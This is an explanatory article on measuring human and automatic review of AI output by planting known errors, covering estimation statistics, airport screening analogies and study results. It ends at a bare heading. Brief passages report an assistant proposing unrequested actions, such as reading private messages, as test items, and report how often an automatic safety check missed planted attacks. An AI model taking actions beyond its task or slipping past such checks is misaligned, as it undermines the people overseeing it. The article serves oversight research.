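*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits Harlan Mills of IBM with the idea of planting errors in a program. Mills's first paper on it was probably *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs*, which *Publications of H.D. Mills* (2017) lists as an IBM technical report from July 1970. The Air Force report compares the method with the way biologists count fish, which is to catch some, tag them and put them back. If a fifth of the next catch has tags, the biologists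 infer that they had tagged about a fifth of all the fish. Similarly, someone who finds a fifth of the planted errors in a program has probably found about a fifth of the real ones.

Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)* (Fobes and McAnulty, 1995) traces the American version to a 1990 law requiring the Federal Aviation Administration to improve airport security. *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (Route Fifty, June 2000) reported that the system would soon reach checkpoints. *One year later* (Schwaninger and Wales) traces the principle back to a 1964 discussion by Broadbent of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

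### Making the errors

The tester should start with a list of errors the AI really makes, found by thoroughly checking its raw drafts. User complaints are a poor source because they only include errors somebody noticed. The planted errors should also be of the kinds the AI commonly makes. Most of the failing claims in Zhu and colleagues' study had the right digits but described the wrong thing, so a test that planted only altered digits would measure how well reviewers catch the less common kind of error.

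The most realistic error to plant is one the AI has already made elsewhere. If it once reported a subsidiary's revenue as the whole group's, the tester can put the same mistake into another brief.

Some of the planted errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, working from a list of 62 types of error. The first set was so easy that it couldn't separate good reviewers from bad ones. Litvak made later sets harder partly by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. All seven errors that got past every AI system in the final test were omissions, so a test that only changed existing text would have missed this weakness.

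The planted errors should vary in difficulty too. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) planted 90 mistakes in copies of five AI papers. The mistakes ranged from simple miscalculations to errors that only someone who knows advanced mathematics would see. They chose papers that team members had co-written, which presumably helped them make changes that were definitely wrong.

A second person should confirm that each planted error is an error and that the original text was right. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes 408 versions of 17 programs, each with one planted error. Occasionally the planted error corrected a real one. A tester could likewise correct an AI's error by accident when changing a figure that was already wrong.

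### Placing and hiding them

Testers should plant errors in a random sample of outputs from ordinary work, at random positions where the type of error allows it. If they choose the places themselves, they may favour prominent sentences or simple files. A 1981 survey of software testing by the US National Bureau of Standards describes a similar proposal by Tausworthe to alter randomly chosen lines of a program.

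It's best to plant only one error per output, because a person who finds three mistakes on the first page will read the second page more carefully. Litvak planted ten errors in each paper and Bianchi and colleagues planted six in each copy, which is probably fine for testing software.

Reviewers also mustn't be able to recognise a planted error by its appearance. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 X-ray images with projected threats. They judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% when the system projected the item onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% when it projected the item onto a bag. Screeners who notice such flaws could start looking for signs of a fake instead of weapons.

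A planted error in a document might stand out because of its writing style, a missing citation or a recent edit in the version history. The tester can check for this by giving a colleague ten planted errors and ten natural ones and asking which are which. A colleague who is only guessing will get about ten of the twenty right.

For each planted error, the tester should record the original text, the changed text, its location and its intended difficulty. The tester should also log whether the reviewer opened the source or ran a test, what they wrote or changed, and whether they approved the output. As few people as possible should have the list of planted errors.

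The tester also needs a rule for what counts as a catch. A reviewer who rejects a brief because of its tone hasn't caught the wrong figure in it, so every rejection needs a written reason. Matching those reasons to the planted errors takes care. Litvak used an AI judge for this and had to revise the process because the early matching methods were too simple.

### From planted errors to real ones

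Suppose reviewers stop or correct 21 of 60 planted errors before use. Their catch rate, *k*, is 35%. There is a simple way to calculate a good approximate 95% interval for it. Pretend that there were four more planted errors, and that the reviewers caught two of them:

*p = (caught + 2) / (planted + 4) = 23 / 64 = 35.9%*

*interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / (planted + 4)) = 35.9% ± 11.8 points*

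That gives a range from about 24% to 48%. (Without the four imaginary errors, the formula works badly for small tests, and gives an interval of zero width if the reviewers catch everything.)

While looking at the same outputs, the reviewers also caught 14 real errors. If they were equally good at catching both kinds, those 14 are about 35% of the real errors. Mills's formula is

*real errors = real errors caught × planted errors / planted errors caught = 14 × 60 / 21 = 40*

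So about 26 real errors escaped. If the catch rate was really 48%, there were only about 29 real errors, and 15 escaped. If it was 24%, there were about 58, and 44 escaped. A larger test narrows the range:

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Estimated real errors if reviewers caught 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 18% to 57% | 25 to 77 |
| 60 | 21 | 24% to 48% | 29 to 58 |
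| 200 | 70 | 29% to 42% | 33 to 49 |

These ranges are still too narrow, because the 14 is also subject to chance. If there were 40 real errors and reviewers had a 35% chance of catching each, they could easily have caught from 8 to 20. Allowing for chance in both numbers widens the range for 60 planted errors to about 24 to 70.

A single error can change the estimate a lot. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives the example of a program with 80 real errors and 20 planted ones, in which a debugger finds 25 errors in total. If five of the 25 are planted, the estimate of real errors is 80, which is correct. If six are planted, it falls to 63, and if four are, it rises to 105.

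Isoda (1995), in *A criticism on the capture-and-recapture method for software reliability assurance*, complains that most of the literature gives a single estimate of the remaining errors without its margin of error. The complaint is fair, since a decision to stop testing depends on how many errors there might be, not just on the best guess. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, had already shown how to calculate correct limits for Mills's method.

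All these intervals also assume that each planted error is an independent trial. One reviewer's results are likely to be related, so planting two errors for each of 30 reviewers would be much more informative than planting 20 for each of three.

The National Bureau of Standards gives a formula by Mills for cases where reviewers find all the planted errors and no real ones. The confidence that no real errors remain is *S / (S + 1)*, where *S* is the number of planted errors. This gives 90% confidence with nine planted errors and 99% with 99. But if the planted errors are glaring, the formula can give 99% confidence in very poor work.

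### If planted errors are easier to catch

Mills's formula assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch planted and real errors. If they aren't, the estimate is wrong by the ratio of the two catch rates:

*estimated total / true total = catch rate for real errors / catch rate for planted errors*

Suppose the reviewers catch 35% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones. The 14 real errors they caught were then out of 70 rather than 40, so they missed 56 rather than 26. If the planted errors were harder to catch than the real ones, the estimate of missed errors would be too high. The 95% interval doesn't account for either problem, and planting more errors of the same kind won't fix them.

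The errors don't all have to be equally difficult. In an example from *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, shown here with the planted errors counted separately, the debugger finds 40% of the easy errors, a sixth of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

| Difficulty | Real errors | Real errors found | Planted errors | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,140 | 456 | 60 | 24 |
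| Medium | 570 | 95 | 30 | 5 |
| Hard | 190 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 1,900 | 551 | 100 | 29 |

Mills's formula gives 551 × 100 / 29 = 1,900, which is exactly right, because the planted errors have the same mix of difficulty as the real ones. If all 100 planted errors had been easy, the debugger would have found 40 of them, and the estimate would have been about 1,380.

Nobody knows the mix of real errors in advance. A tester can make a separate estimate for each level of difficulty, but this fails for the hardest errors if reviewers catch none of them, planted or real, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Litvak considers using the catch rate for each type of error to estimate how common that type is, but runs into the same problem with types that no system can catch.

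The evidence on whether planted errors resemble real ones is mixed. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* concludes that planted and real errors were about equally hard to find overall, although difficulty varied a lot among errors of the same type. Its argument is that both kinds could be arbitrarily hard to find, but two groups can have the same range of difficulty and still differ on average.

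Airport data provide a more direct comparison. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied 1,199,838 projected images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items, which was lower than their hit rate for projected images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who detects 90% of projected threats shouldn't be expected to detect 90% of real ones. (The difficulty of the covert tests depended on which items the airport chose and where it hid them, so the size of the gap may not apply elsewhere.)

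Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better in the covert tests. Those whose hit rate on the images was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between screeners, had about 50% higher odds of finding a real item. So planted errors can be useful for comparing teams, or the same team before and after training, even if people catch a larger share of planted errors than of real ones.

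### Separating a missing check from a failed one

A reviewer who misses a planted error may not have opened the source, or may have opened it and not seen the problem. Logs of opened files only partly distinguish these cases, so the test should also include errors that anyone who looks at the source would see immediately. For example, a brief might say that a company was founded in 1987 when the first line of the source says 1978. These errors have to look normal in the draft, or they will prompt reviewers to check the source.

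Suppose 20 of the 60 planted errors are like this, and reviewers catch 12 of them but only nine of the 40 subtler ones. If everyone who opened the source noticed and corrected the obvious errors, coverage was about 60%, so reviewers probably opened the source for about 24 of the subtler errors and caught 37.5% of those. The overall catch rate is still 21 out of 60, but reviewers clearly need both to open the source more often and to catch more errors when they do. Getting everyone to open the source would only raise the catch rate for subtle errors from 22.5% to 37.5%.

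This calculation works only if reviewers are equally likely to open the source for both kinds of error, which is a good reason to assign the errors to outputs at random. A precise estimate also needs more than 20 obvious errors, since the 95% interval for 12 out of 20 is 39% to 78%. If reviewers opened the source for 90% of the outputs, according to the logs, but caught only 60% of the obvious errors, many of them were opening files without reading them.

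A few errors can also test whether anyone read the draft at all. If a sentence says that profits "fell from £4 million to £6 million", a reader can spot the mistake without checking a source. A much harder error to catch is a number that matches the filing but belongs to a different company in the same group, which tests whether the reviewer understood the filing.

A comment like "is this figure right?" followed by an approval should count as a detection without a correction.

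### Scoring false alarms

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. The test therefore also needs outputs that the tester has thoroughly checked and found to be right. Suppose two reviewers each see 60 outputs with planted errors and 140 correct ones:

| | Outputs with planted errors rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 21 of 60 (35%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Ben | 48 of 60 (80%) | 105 of 140 (75%) |

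Ben's catch rate is more than twice Ana's, but he is almost as likely to reject a correct output as a wrong one. If they each reviewed 1,000 ordinary outputs, of which 50 were wrong, Ana would reject about 18 wrong outputs and 48 correct ones. Ben would reject 40 wrong ones and about 713 correct ones. Only 5% of Ben's rejections would be justified, about the same as if he rejected outputs at random.

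Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a wrong output from a right one, from the response criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they object. Training that raises a team's catch rate from 35% to 50% may have improved its sensitivity or just made everyone quicker to object, in which case false alarms will rise too. This is why Fobes and McAnulty wanted projected images to improve sensitivity.

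When a reviewer rejects work that has no planted error, someone has to check whether the reviewer found a real error before counting the rejection as a false alarm. When Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 316 mistakes that their AI checker had flagged in published papers, 263 (83%) were real. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and caught 60% of planted ones, which suggests 7.8 real mistakes per paper if every flag was correct. Counting only 83% of the flags as correct reduces the estimate to about 6.5. This is still approximate because they measured false alarms only in papers with at least one apparently serious mistake.

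Litvak found that systems that made more comments generally caught more errors, but didn't measure false alarms. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and caught 66 of the 100 planted errors, while the review tool Reviewer3 made 125 comments and caught 30. Without checking the other comments, we can't tell how much of this difference comes from skill and how much from a lower threshold for flagging problems.

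The airport in Buser and colleagues' study couldn't measure false alarms. Its system counted how many bags without a projected threat the screeners rejected, but many of the rejected bags contained liquids or electronics that broke the rules. One solution is to show screeners complete images of bags known to contain nothing forbidden. The equivalent in a test of AI output is to include outputs already checked and found correct.

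### How the test changes what people do

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Fobes and McAnulty attribute it to screeners' expectations. Someone who almost never sees a bomb needs more evidence to decide that an object is one. They may then miss real bombs, which makes bombs seem even rarer.

Planting errors makes errors more common, so reviewers will probably catch a larger share of them than usual. If 2% of outputs contain real errors and the tester plants errors in another 20%, reviewers will face 11 times as many errors as usual. Planting errors in 1% of outputs would only raise the total to 3%, but the tester would then need 6,000 outputs to plant 60 errors. A small organisation may have to run the test for several months, or plant fewer errors and accept a wider interval around the estimated catch rate.

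Airports raise the rate at which screeners see threats to keep them alert. In Buser and colleagues' study, the system added a threat to 2.9% of bag images, or about one in 35. The hit rate therefore measures how well screeners do when they see threats regularly, not how well they would do if the airport switched the system off. Similarly, a company that plants errors once a year can't assume that its reviewers catch errors at the same rate for the rest of the year.

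People who expect planted errors may check more. Logs that start before the test is announced can help measure this. Suppose reviewers opened the source for 30% of outputs before they heard about the test and for 45% during it, when they caught 35% of the planted errors. If their checks were otherwise the same, their usual catch rate would be about 35% × 30 / 45, or 23%. That's probably still too high, because people who know about a test are likely to look harder at the sources they open.

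Immediate feedback adds to the problem, because every message saying "you missed one" is a reminder to check. Airport systems tell screeners straight away whether the threat was real, which makes sense because the systems are also used for training. For measurement, it's better to save the results until the end.

Reviewers can also learn to recognize the planted errors. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just seen the same images many times. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year, so some could have stayed in use for a long time. A tester should avoid reusing planted errors with the same team, because colleagues will talk about them.

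### Consent and removal

A planted-error test involves some deception, because reviewers can't know which outputs contain the errors. But the organisation can tell them beforehand that it will add known errors to some AI drafts over the next six months, what it will record, and who will see the results. Even airport security works this way. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the system was monitoring them, and Fobes and McAnulty's plan for a trial at Los Angeles airport included a consent form.

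Announcing the test well in advance is usually better than running it in secret, and logs can be used to estimate how much the announcement changed people's behaviour. A secret test would give a better picture of normal behaviour, but staff who found out about it might reasonably feel that their employer had tricked them. They might also assume that the next real error is another test and not report it.

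The organisation should also promise not to judge individuals by their results. A reviewer who catches 35% of errors on average has a 12% chance of missing all five planted errors in a short test. European rules require airport screeners with low scores to do extra training, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores, but screeners see far more than five planted items. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per person were enough for a reliability of 0.7, where 0 means that differences between people's scores are pure chance and 1 means that they are entirely real. A reliability of 0.7 gives a first indication of who performs better. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when the scores have consequences, took 481 images on average.

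The biggest danger is that someone uses an output containing a planted error. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, repeats a software engineering guide's warning about the "obvious risk of leaving them there". At an airport, the fake gun exists only in the X-ray image, so a screener who misses it hasn't let anything dangerous onto a plane. An office can do the same by keeping a correct master copy of each output and showing the reviewer an altered version. When the reviewer approves that version, the system releases the master copy with any other changes the reviewer made.

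Catching planted errors when a draft is approved doesn't stop them from spreading earlier. A reviewer might copy a wrong figure into an email or mention it in a meeting before approving the draft. If even a brief mistake could hurt someone, as with a drug dose, the test should use simulated cases instead. Reviewers will know these aren't real, so the test can measure how well they detect errors, but not how often they check in ordinary work.

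At the end, the tester should account for every planted error. In the example above, the reviewers caught 21 and the system removed 39. Someone should then search the released documents for the altered text.

Outputs in which a reviewer caught a planted error need another review, since they may contain real errors too. At the airport, screeners who spotted a projected threat had to inspect the bag again without it. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who only ever see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system confirms that it didn't add a threat.

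The tester should debrief reviewers soon after the test. Reviewers should see the planted errors they missed, learn that nobody used those errors, and be able to dispute them. Some disputes will be justified because planted errors can be ambiguous, and the tester should remove those errors from the results.

If planting errors is too risky, two people can review the same outputs independently. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* credits this alternative to M. Hyman. The errors one reviewer finds serve as the planted ones, so the estimated total is the product of the two reviewers' error counts divided by the number of errors they both found. If each finds 25 errors and four are the same, the estimate is 156, with a 90% interval from 88 to 328. If seven are the same, the estimate is 89. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to find the same easy errors. This method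 also can't show how often people check when nobody has asked them to.

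## What planted-error experiments have found

Before making automatic checks the default in Claude Code, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

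Only 143 testers (13.6%, 95% interval about 12% to 16%) refused the command. Each tester saw just one planted command, so nobody could become suspicious after spotting an earlier one.

Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers. Anthropic says the swap came "partway through each session" and doesn't say it chose the moment at random. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so if they received most of the late swaps, the lower rate might reflect carelessness rather than fatigue. Random timing wouldn't completely solve this, because only a long session can have a late swap. A fairer comparison would be between testers whose sessions were equally long but who saw the command at different points.

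The testers also had little at stake, because they weren't working on their own code and may have assumed, correctly, that the researchers wouldn't let them break anything. A developer whose own files are at risk would probably be more careful. But people also tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, so the 13.6% could be too high or too low for ordinary work.

It isn't clear how much the testers knew about commands either. They are "professional testers" in the text of Anthropic's post, but "paid developers" in a chart caption reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Someone who can't read a command may approve it out of ignorance rather than inattention, which would need a different remedy.

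Anthropic ran the same commands through its automatic check, which blocked 937 of them (89%). Its block rate didn't change with session length, so the late commands probably weren't harder to recognise. Testers had approved 800 of the commands that the check blocked and refused six of the 116 that it allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total only to 943. They refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful where the check failed. People might look more carefully if they saw only the few prompts that a check couldn't settle, but this experiment didn't test that.

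The post justifies a change to Anthropic's product, and it doesn't report how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands in this experiment. Willison accepts that people asked to click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands it should have caught. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave the check a harder test by planting artificial attacks in records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% covers both attacks that Apollo had shown Anthropic and attacks it had withheld, so the miss rate for unfamiliar attacks may be higher.

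### People supervising an everyday assistant

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

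The 34 people who had to decide on every action refused the seven unrequested ones 59.6% of the time and the necessary ones about 6% of the time. Only four people refused the unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, perhaps because many people would be glad of it. Between 65% and 79% refused each of the other six unrequested actions, for a catch rate of 68% across those six.

Yan's participants did better than Anthropic's testers even though they spent only about eight seconds on each decision. Their prompts described each action in ordinary words, and they had nothing to do except supervise. More than a third of the requests they saw were unwarranted, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. As with airport screeners, people probably object more readily when they see problems often.

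Yan gave another 44 people an assistant, but had an AI model approve its safer actions first. This left them only ten actions to decide on, including all seven unrequested ones. They refused 54% of the unrequested actions, so removing the harmless prompts didn't noticeably improve their decisions.

Another 35 people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two thirds of the time. Their rules and refusals together stopped only 40% of the unrequested actions.

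Yan added some people to this last group after the random assignment had ended, and the three versions differed in several ways at once, so it's hard to know why the rules did badly. Still, people caught between 40% and 60% of the same seven planted actions, depending on how the software asked for permission.

### Doctors given faulty AI advice

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients, four of which contained significant errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a blood clot. The fourth suggested that a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, had a stomach bug.

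PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the errors on average. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child.

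Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edit log would show that they had changed the draft, but not that they had missed the error.

After the exercise, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% said they trusted the AI. All but one had just sent at least one reply containing an error. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no such error, so the physicians may reasonably have been thinking of those. But a hospital that relied on this survey would have had little warning that physicians were sending replies with errors.

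The physicians all came from one hospital system, and the two-thirds figure depends heavily on which errors were planted. Four misspelled medicine names would probably have given a different result from four missed emergencies. Physicians might also be more careful with real patients, although on a busy day they would have less time for each message.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that measured how much faulty advice harmed the diagnoses of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

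The physicians who received some faulty recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, these physicians were right about 62% of the time in those cases.

The 62% isn't a catch rate, because only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and a doctor who reaches the right diagnosis without seeing the advice hasn't caught an error. The trial also compared faulty advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. Some of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the other physicians, so the trial can't show that doctors would have done better without AI.

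Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. It again used six cases, three with planted errors. Half of the physicians were told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three AI models from different families. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other half's, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Because they received both cues, we can't tell which one helped. The traffic light also wouldn't help with an error that all three models missed.

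Experience gives some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggested rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
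|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a test without planted errors would have missed most of the difference between them. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

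### Noticing an error without changing anything

An expert may notice an error and still leave their own work unchanged. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), the experts were 12 people with teaching experience, and the AI scored teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts scored 12 videos themselves, then saw the AI's scores and reasons. They rated how much they agreed with each one and could revise their own score. They knew the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had altered some of its scores by at least two points.

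If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points out, 41% of those three points out and 55% of those four points out, which is the whole length of the scale.

The experts revised their own scores in 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of those where the AI was right. Their agreement ratings differed clearly between the AI's wrong and right scores, but their revision rates hardly differed. Revisions alone would have suggested that the experts noticed very little.

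Still, the low revision rate doesn't mean that the experts let the errors through. They had given their own scores before seeing the AI's, so an expert who thought the AI was wrong had good reason to change nothing. Only 17% of the revisions they made after seeing a planted error moved towards the false score, or about 11 of the 312 cases. To measure correction, Dong and colleagues would have needed to make the experts responsible for the AI's score and see whether they fixed it.

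Some of the missed errors may also have been honest disagreements. Dong and colleagues threw out eight of their 34 planted errors because the right score was unclear or depended on knowledge from outside the video. One researcher decided the correct scores, partly using the AI's comments. The experts often disagreed with one another before they saw any AI score.

Reviewers who see the AI's opinion first may stop searching for themselves. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review the programs. Most of the problems were issues such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and the rest were bugs. For some reviews, the developers started with a list of comments from GPT-4, a model now long out of date.

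A typical review found 50% of the planted problems, with or without the AI's comments. The AI's comments alone identified 42% on average. If developers had searched as well with the comments as without them, and if their misses had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have ended up with about 71% (100% minus half of the 58% that the AI missed). Instead, they mostly kept to the places the AI had pointed out. Across all the reviews of each type, developers who started without the AI's comments commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started with them.

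When Tufano and colleagues gave the developers a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem, the developers usually reported all of them, so they were willing to use good advice. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the developer has submitted their own, which would keep the two searches separate. This is sensible, although it would take longer. A current model would find more of the problems than GPT-4 did, but developers who trust it more might also search less.

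### Automatic checkers

An automatic checker's score can range from zero to perfect, depending on which errors the tester plants. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments in which Claude checked five short Python functions, each containing one planted bug. Claude found all five bugs on every run when they were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. When recognising the bug required knowledge of a particular field, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function.

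In one of these functions, the planted bug was the wrong method of interpolating a rate. All five AI reviews missed it, flagging an assumption about sorting instead, and rated the code correct. A tester who counted every review with a comment as a catch would have recorded five catches instead of zero.

In a later experiment in the same paper, four models each reviewed five functions five times, for a total of 100 reviews. Repeating reviews is a good way to find out whether a model gives consistent answers, but it can make a test look bigger than it is. This experiment tested only five bugs, and another five could have given a very different result.

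*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) compared four versions of an AI code-review system on eight cases with planted defects. One version seemed better than another until the analysis accounted for the relationship between results from the same case. With eight cases, even a lopsided result can be luck. For example, version A might beat version B on five cases and tie on three. If the versions are equally good, a result that lopsided in either direction has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% limit. Version A would need at least six wins and no losses to get below that limit. The paper sensibly concludes that the test was too small to detect a difference, not that there was none.

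Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Together, the 11 systems caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so combining different models was much more useful than repeating one.

The systems still missed some of the same errors. If each had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. Seven got past every system, and all seven were omissions. For one of the seven, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of any plan they had registered in advance. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results that worked.

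The 93 also doesn't account for the time it takes to read the systems' 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms, so the combined list could contain many real problems or be mostly a waste of time. The commercial tool Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper and caught 57 errors, while GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents and caught 71. But Refine.ink caught the most errors that no other system found, so it may be worth the money for an important paper.

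Litvak cites a similar study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which the best system found 71.6% of planted errors across eight scientific fields. The match with Litvak's 71 is probably a coincidence, since that score depends partly on how difficult Litvak made the test. Litvak also didn't check all 100 errors by hand.

### Why the catch rates can't be averaged

The experiments on people differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

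| Experiment | Reviewers | Planted errors | What counted as a catch | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One command per session | Refusing the command | 13.6% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 actions | Refusing the action | 59.6% |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians | 4 of 18 drafts | Removing the error | About 33% |
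| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | 26 of 120 scores, plus 8 later excluded | Disagreeing with the AI's score | 44% |
| Tufano and colleagues, no AI help | Professional developers | 1 to 7 problems per program | Reporting the problem | 50% (median) |

The average of the first four catch rates is 38%. Pooling the individual decisions instead gives about 27%, because Anthropic's testers made more than 60% of them. Neither figure describes a particular group doing a particular job, and one more large experiment could change the pooled figure a lot.

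The rates measure different things. Dong and colleagues made their experts give an opinion on every score, so the 44% is close to a pure detection rate. Biro and colleagues' physicians had to notice the error and remove it, so their rate combines detection with correction. Anthropic's testers could approve a prompt without reading it, so the 13.6% also depends on how often they read the prompts.

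Dong and colleagues compared small errors with large ones and found that obvious errors are easier to catch. But the clearly dangerous command had the lowest catch rate in the table. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and had seen many harmless prompts, so their workload and expectations may have mattered more than how obvious the danger was.

The effect of expertise is just as hard to judge across experiments, because the planted errors differed in difficulty. The physicians caught a smaller share of errors than Yan's participants, who had no special training, but a missed emergency in a medical message is a much subtler error than an unwanted lounge pass. Dratsch and colleagues provide better evidence, because radiologists with different amounts of experience all looked at the same mammograms.

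None of these experiments put anyone's patient, money or code at risk, so they can't show how much the stakes affect checking. To find out, researchers would have to give similar people the same errors in work with different consequences, but planting errors in the most serious work is often too dangerous.

Even a single experiment does not give a catch rate that applies everywhere, because the rate depends on the mix of errors. If another AI system made the same kinds of scoring error as the one Dong and colleagues tested, but 80% of its errors were two points out, 15% three and 5% four, the same experts would catch about 32% of them. If 10% were two points out, 20% three and 70% four, they would catch about 50%, despite being no better at checking. An organisation that wants to use a catch rate from an experiment therefore needs to know which errors its own AI makes and how often it makes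 each.

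## Auditing a random sample of accepted outputs

An organisation can find out how many of an AI's own mistakes get through by auditing outputs that people have already accepted, whereas a test with planted errors measures how well people catch the mistakes someone chose to plant. Lijo uses this kind of audit to measure escaped errors, and counts as an error anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or a made-up citation.

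The organisation lists every output that people accepted over some period, and a computer picks from the list at random, because teams would probably choose their best work. The auditors need each output exactly as people used it, since a later correction would hide an error that people had accepted. Someone other than the original user then opens every source, redoes every calculation or runs the code on awkward inputs. This can take many times longer than an ordinary check, so it's only practical for a sample.

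The auditor shouldn't see the first reviewer's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend items missing from a catalogue, showed people an AI judge's verdict on the form they used to label the items, and acknowledges that this pulls the labels towards the verdict. Even if the form hides the first reviewer's verdict, an auditor who is given only accepted outputs already knows it. Mixing in some rejected outputs solves this.

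If auditors check 200 accepted outputs and find six wrong, the escaped-error rate is 3%. The formula used earlier for planted errors, which adds four imaginary cases, gives a 95% interval from about 1% to 7%. If people accepted 10,000 outputs that quarter, about 300 contained errors, but the true number could easily be anywhere from 130 to 660.

### When the audit finds nothing

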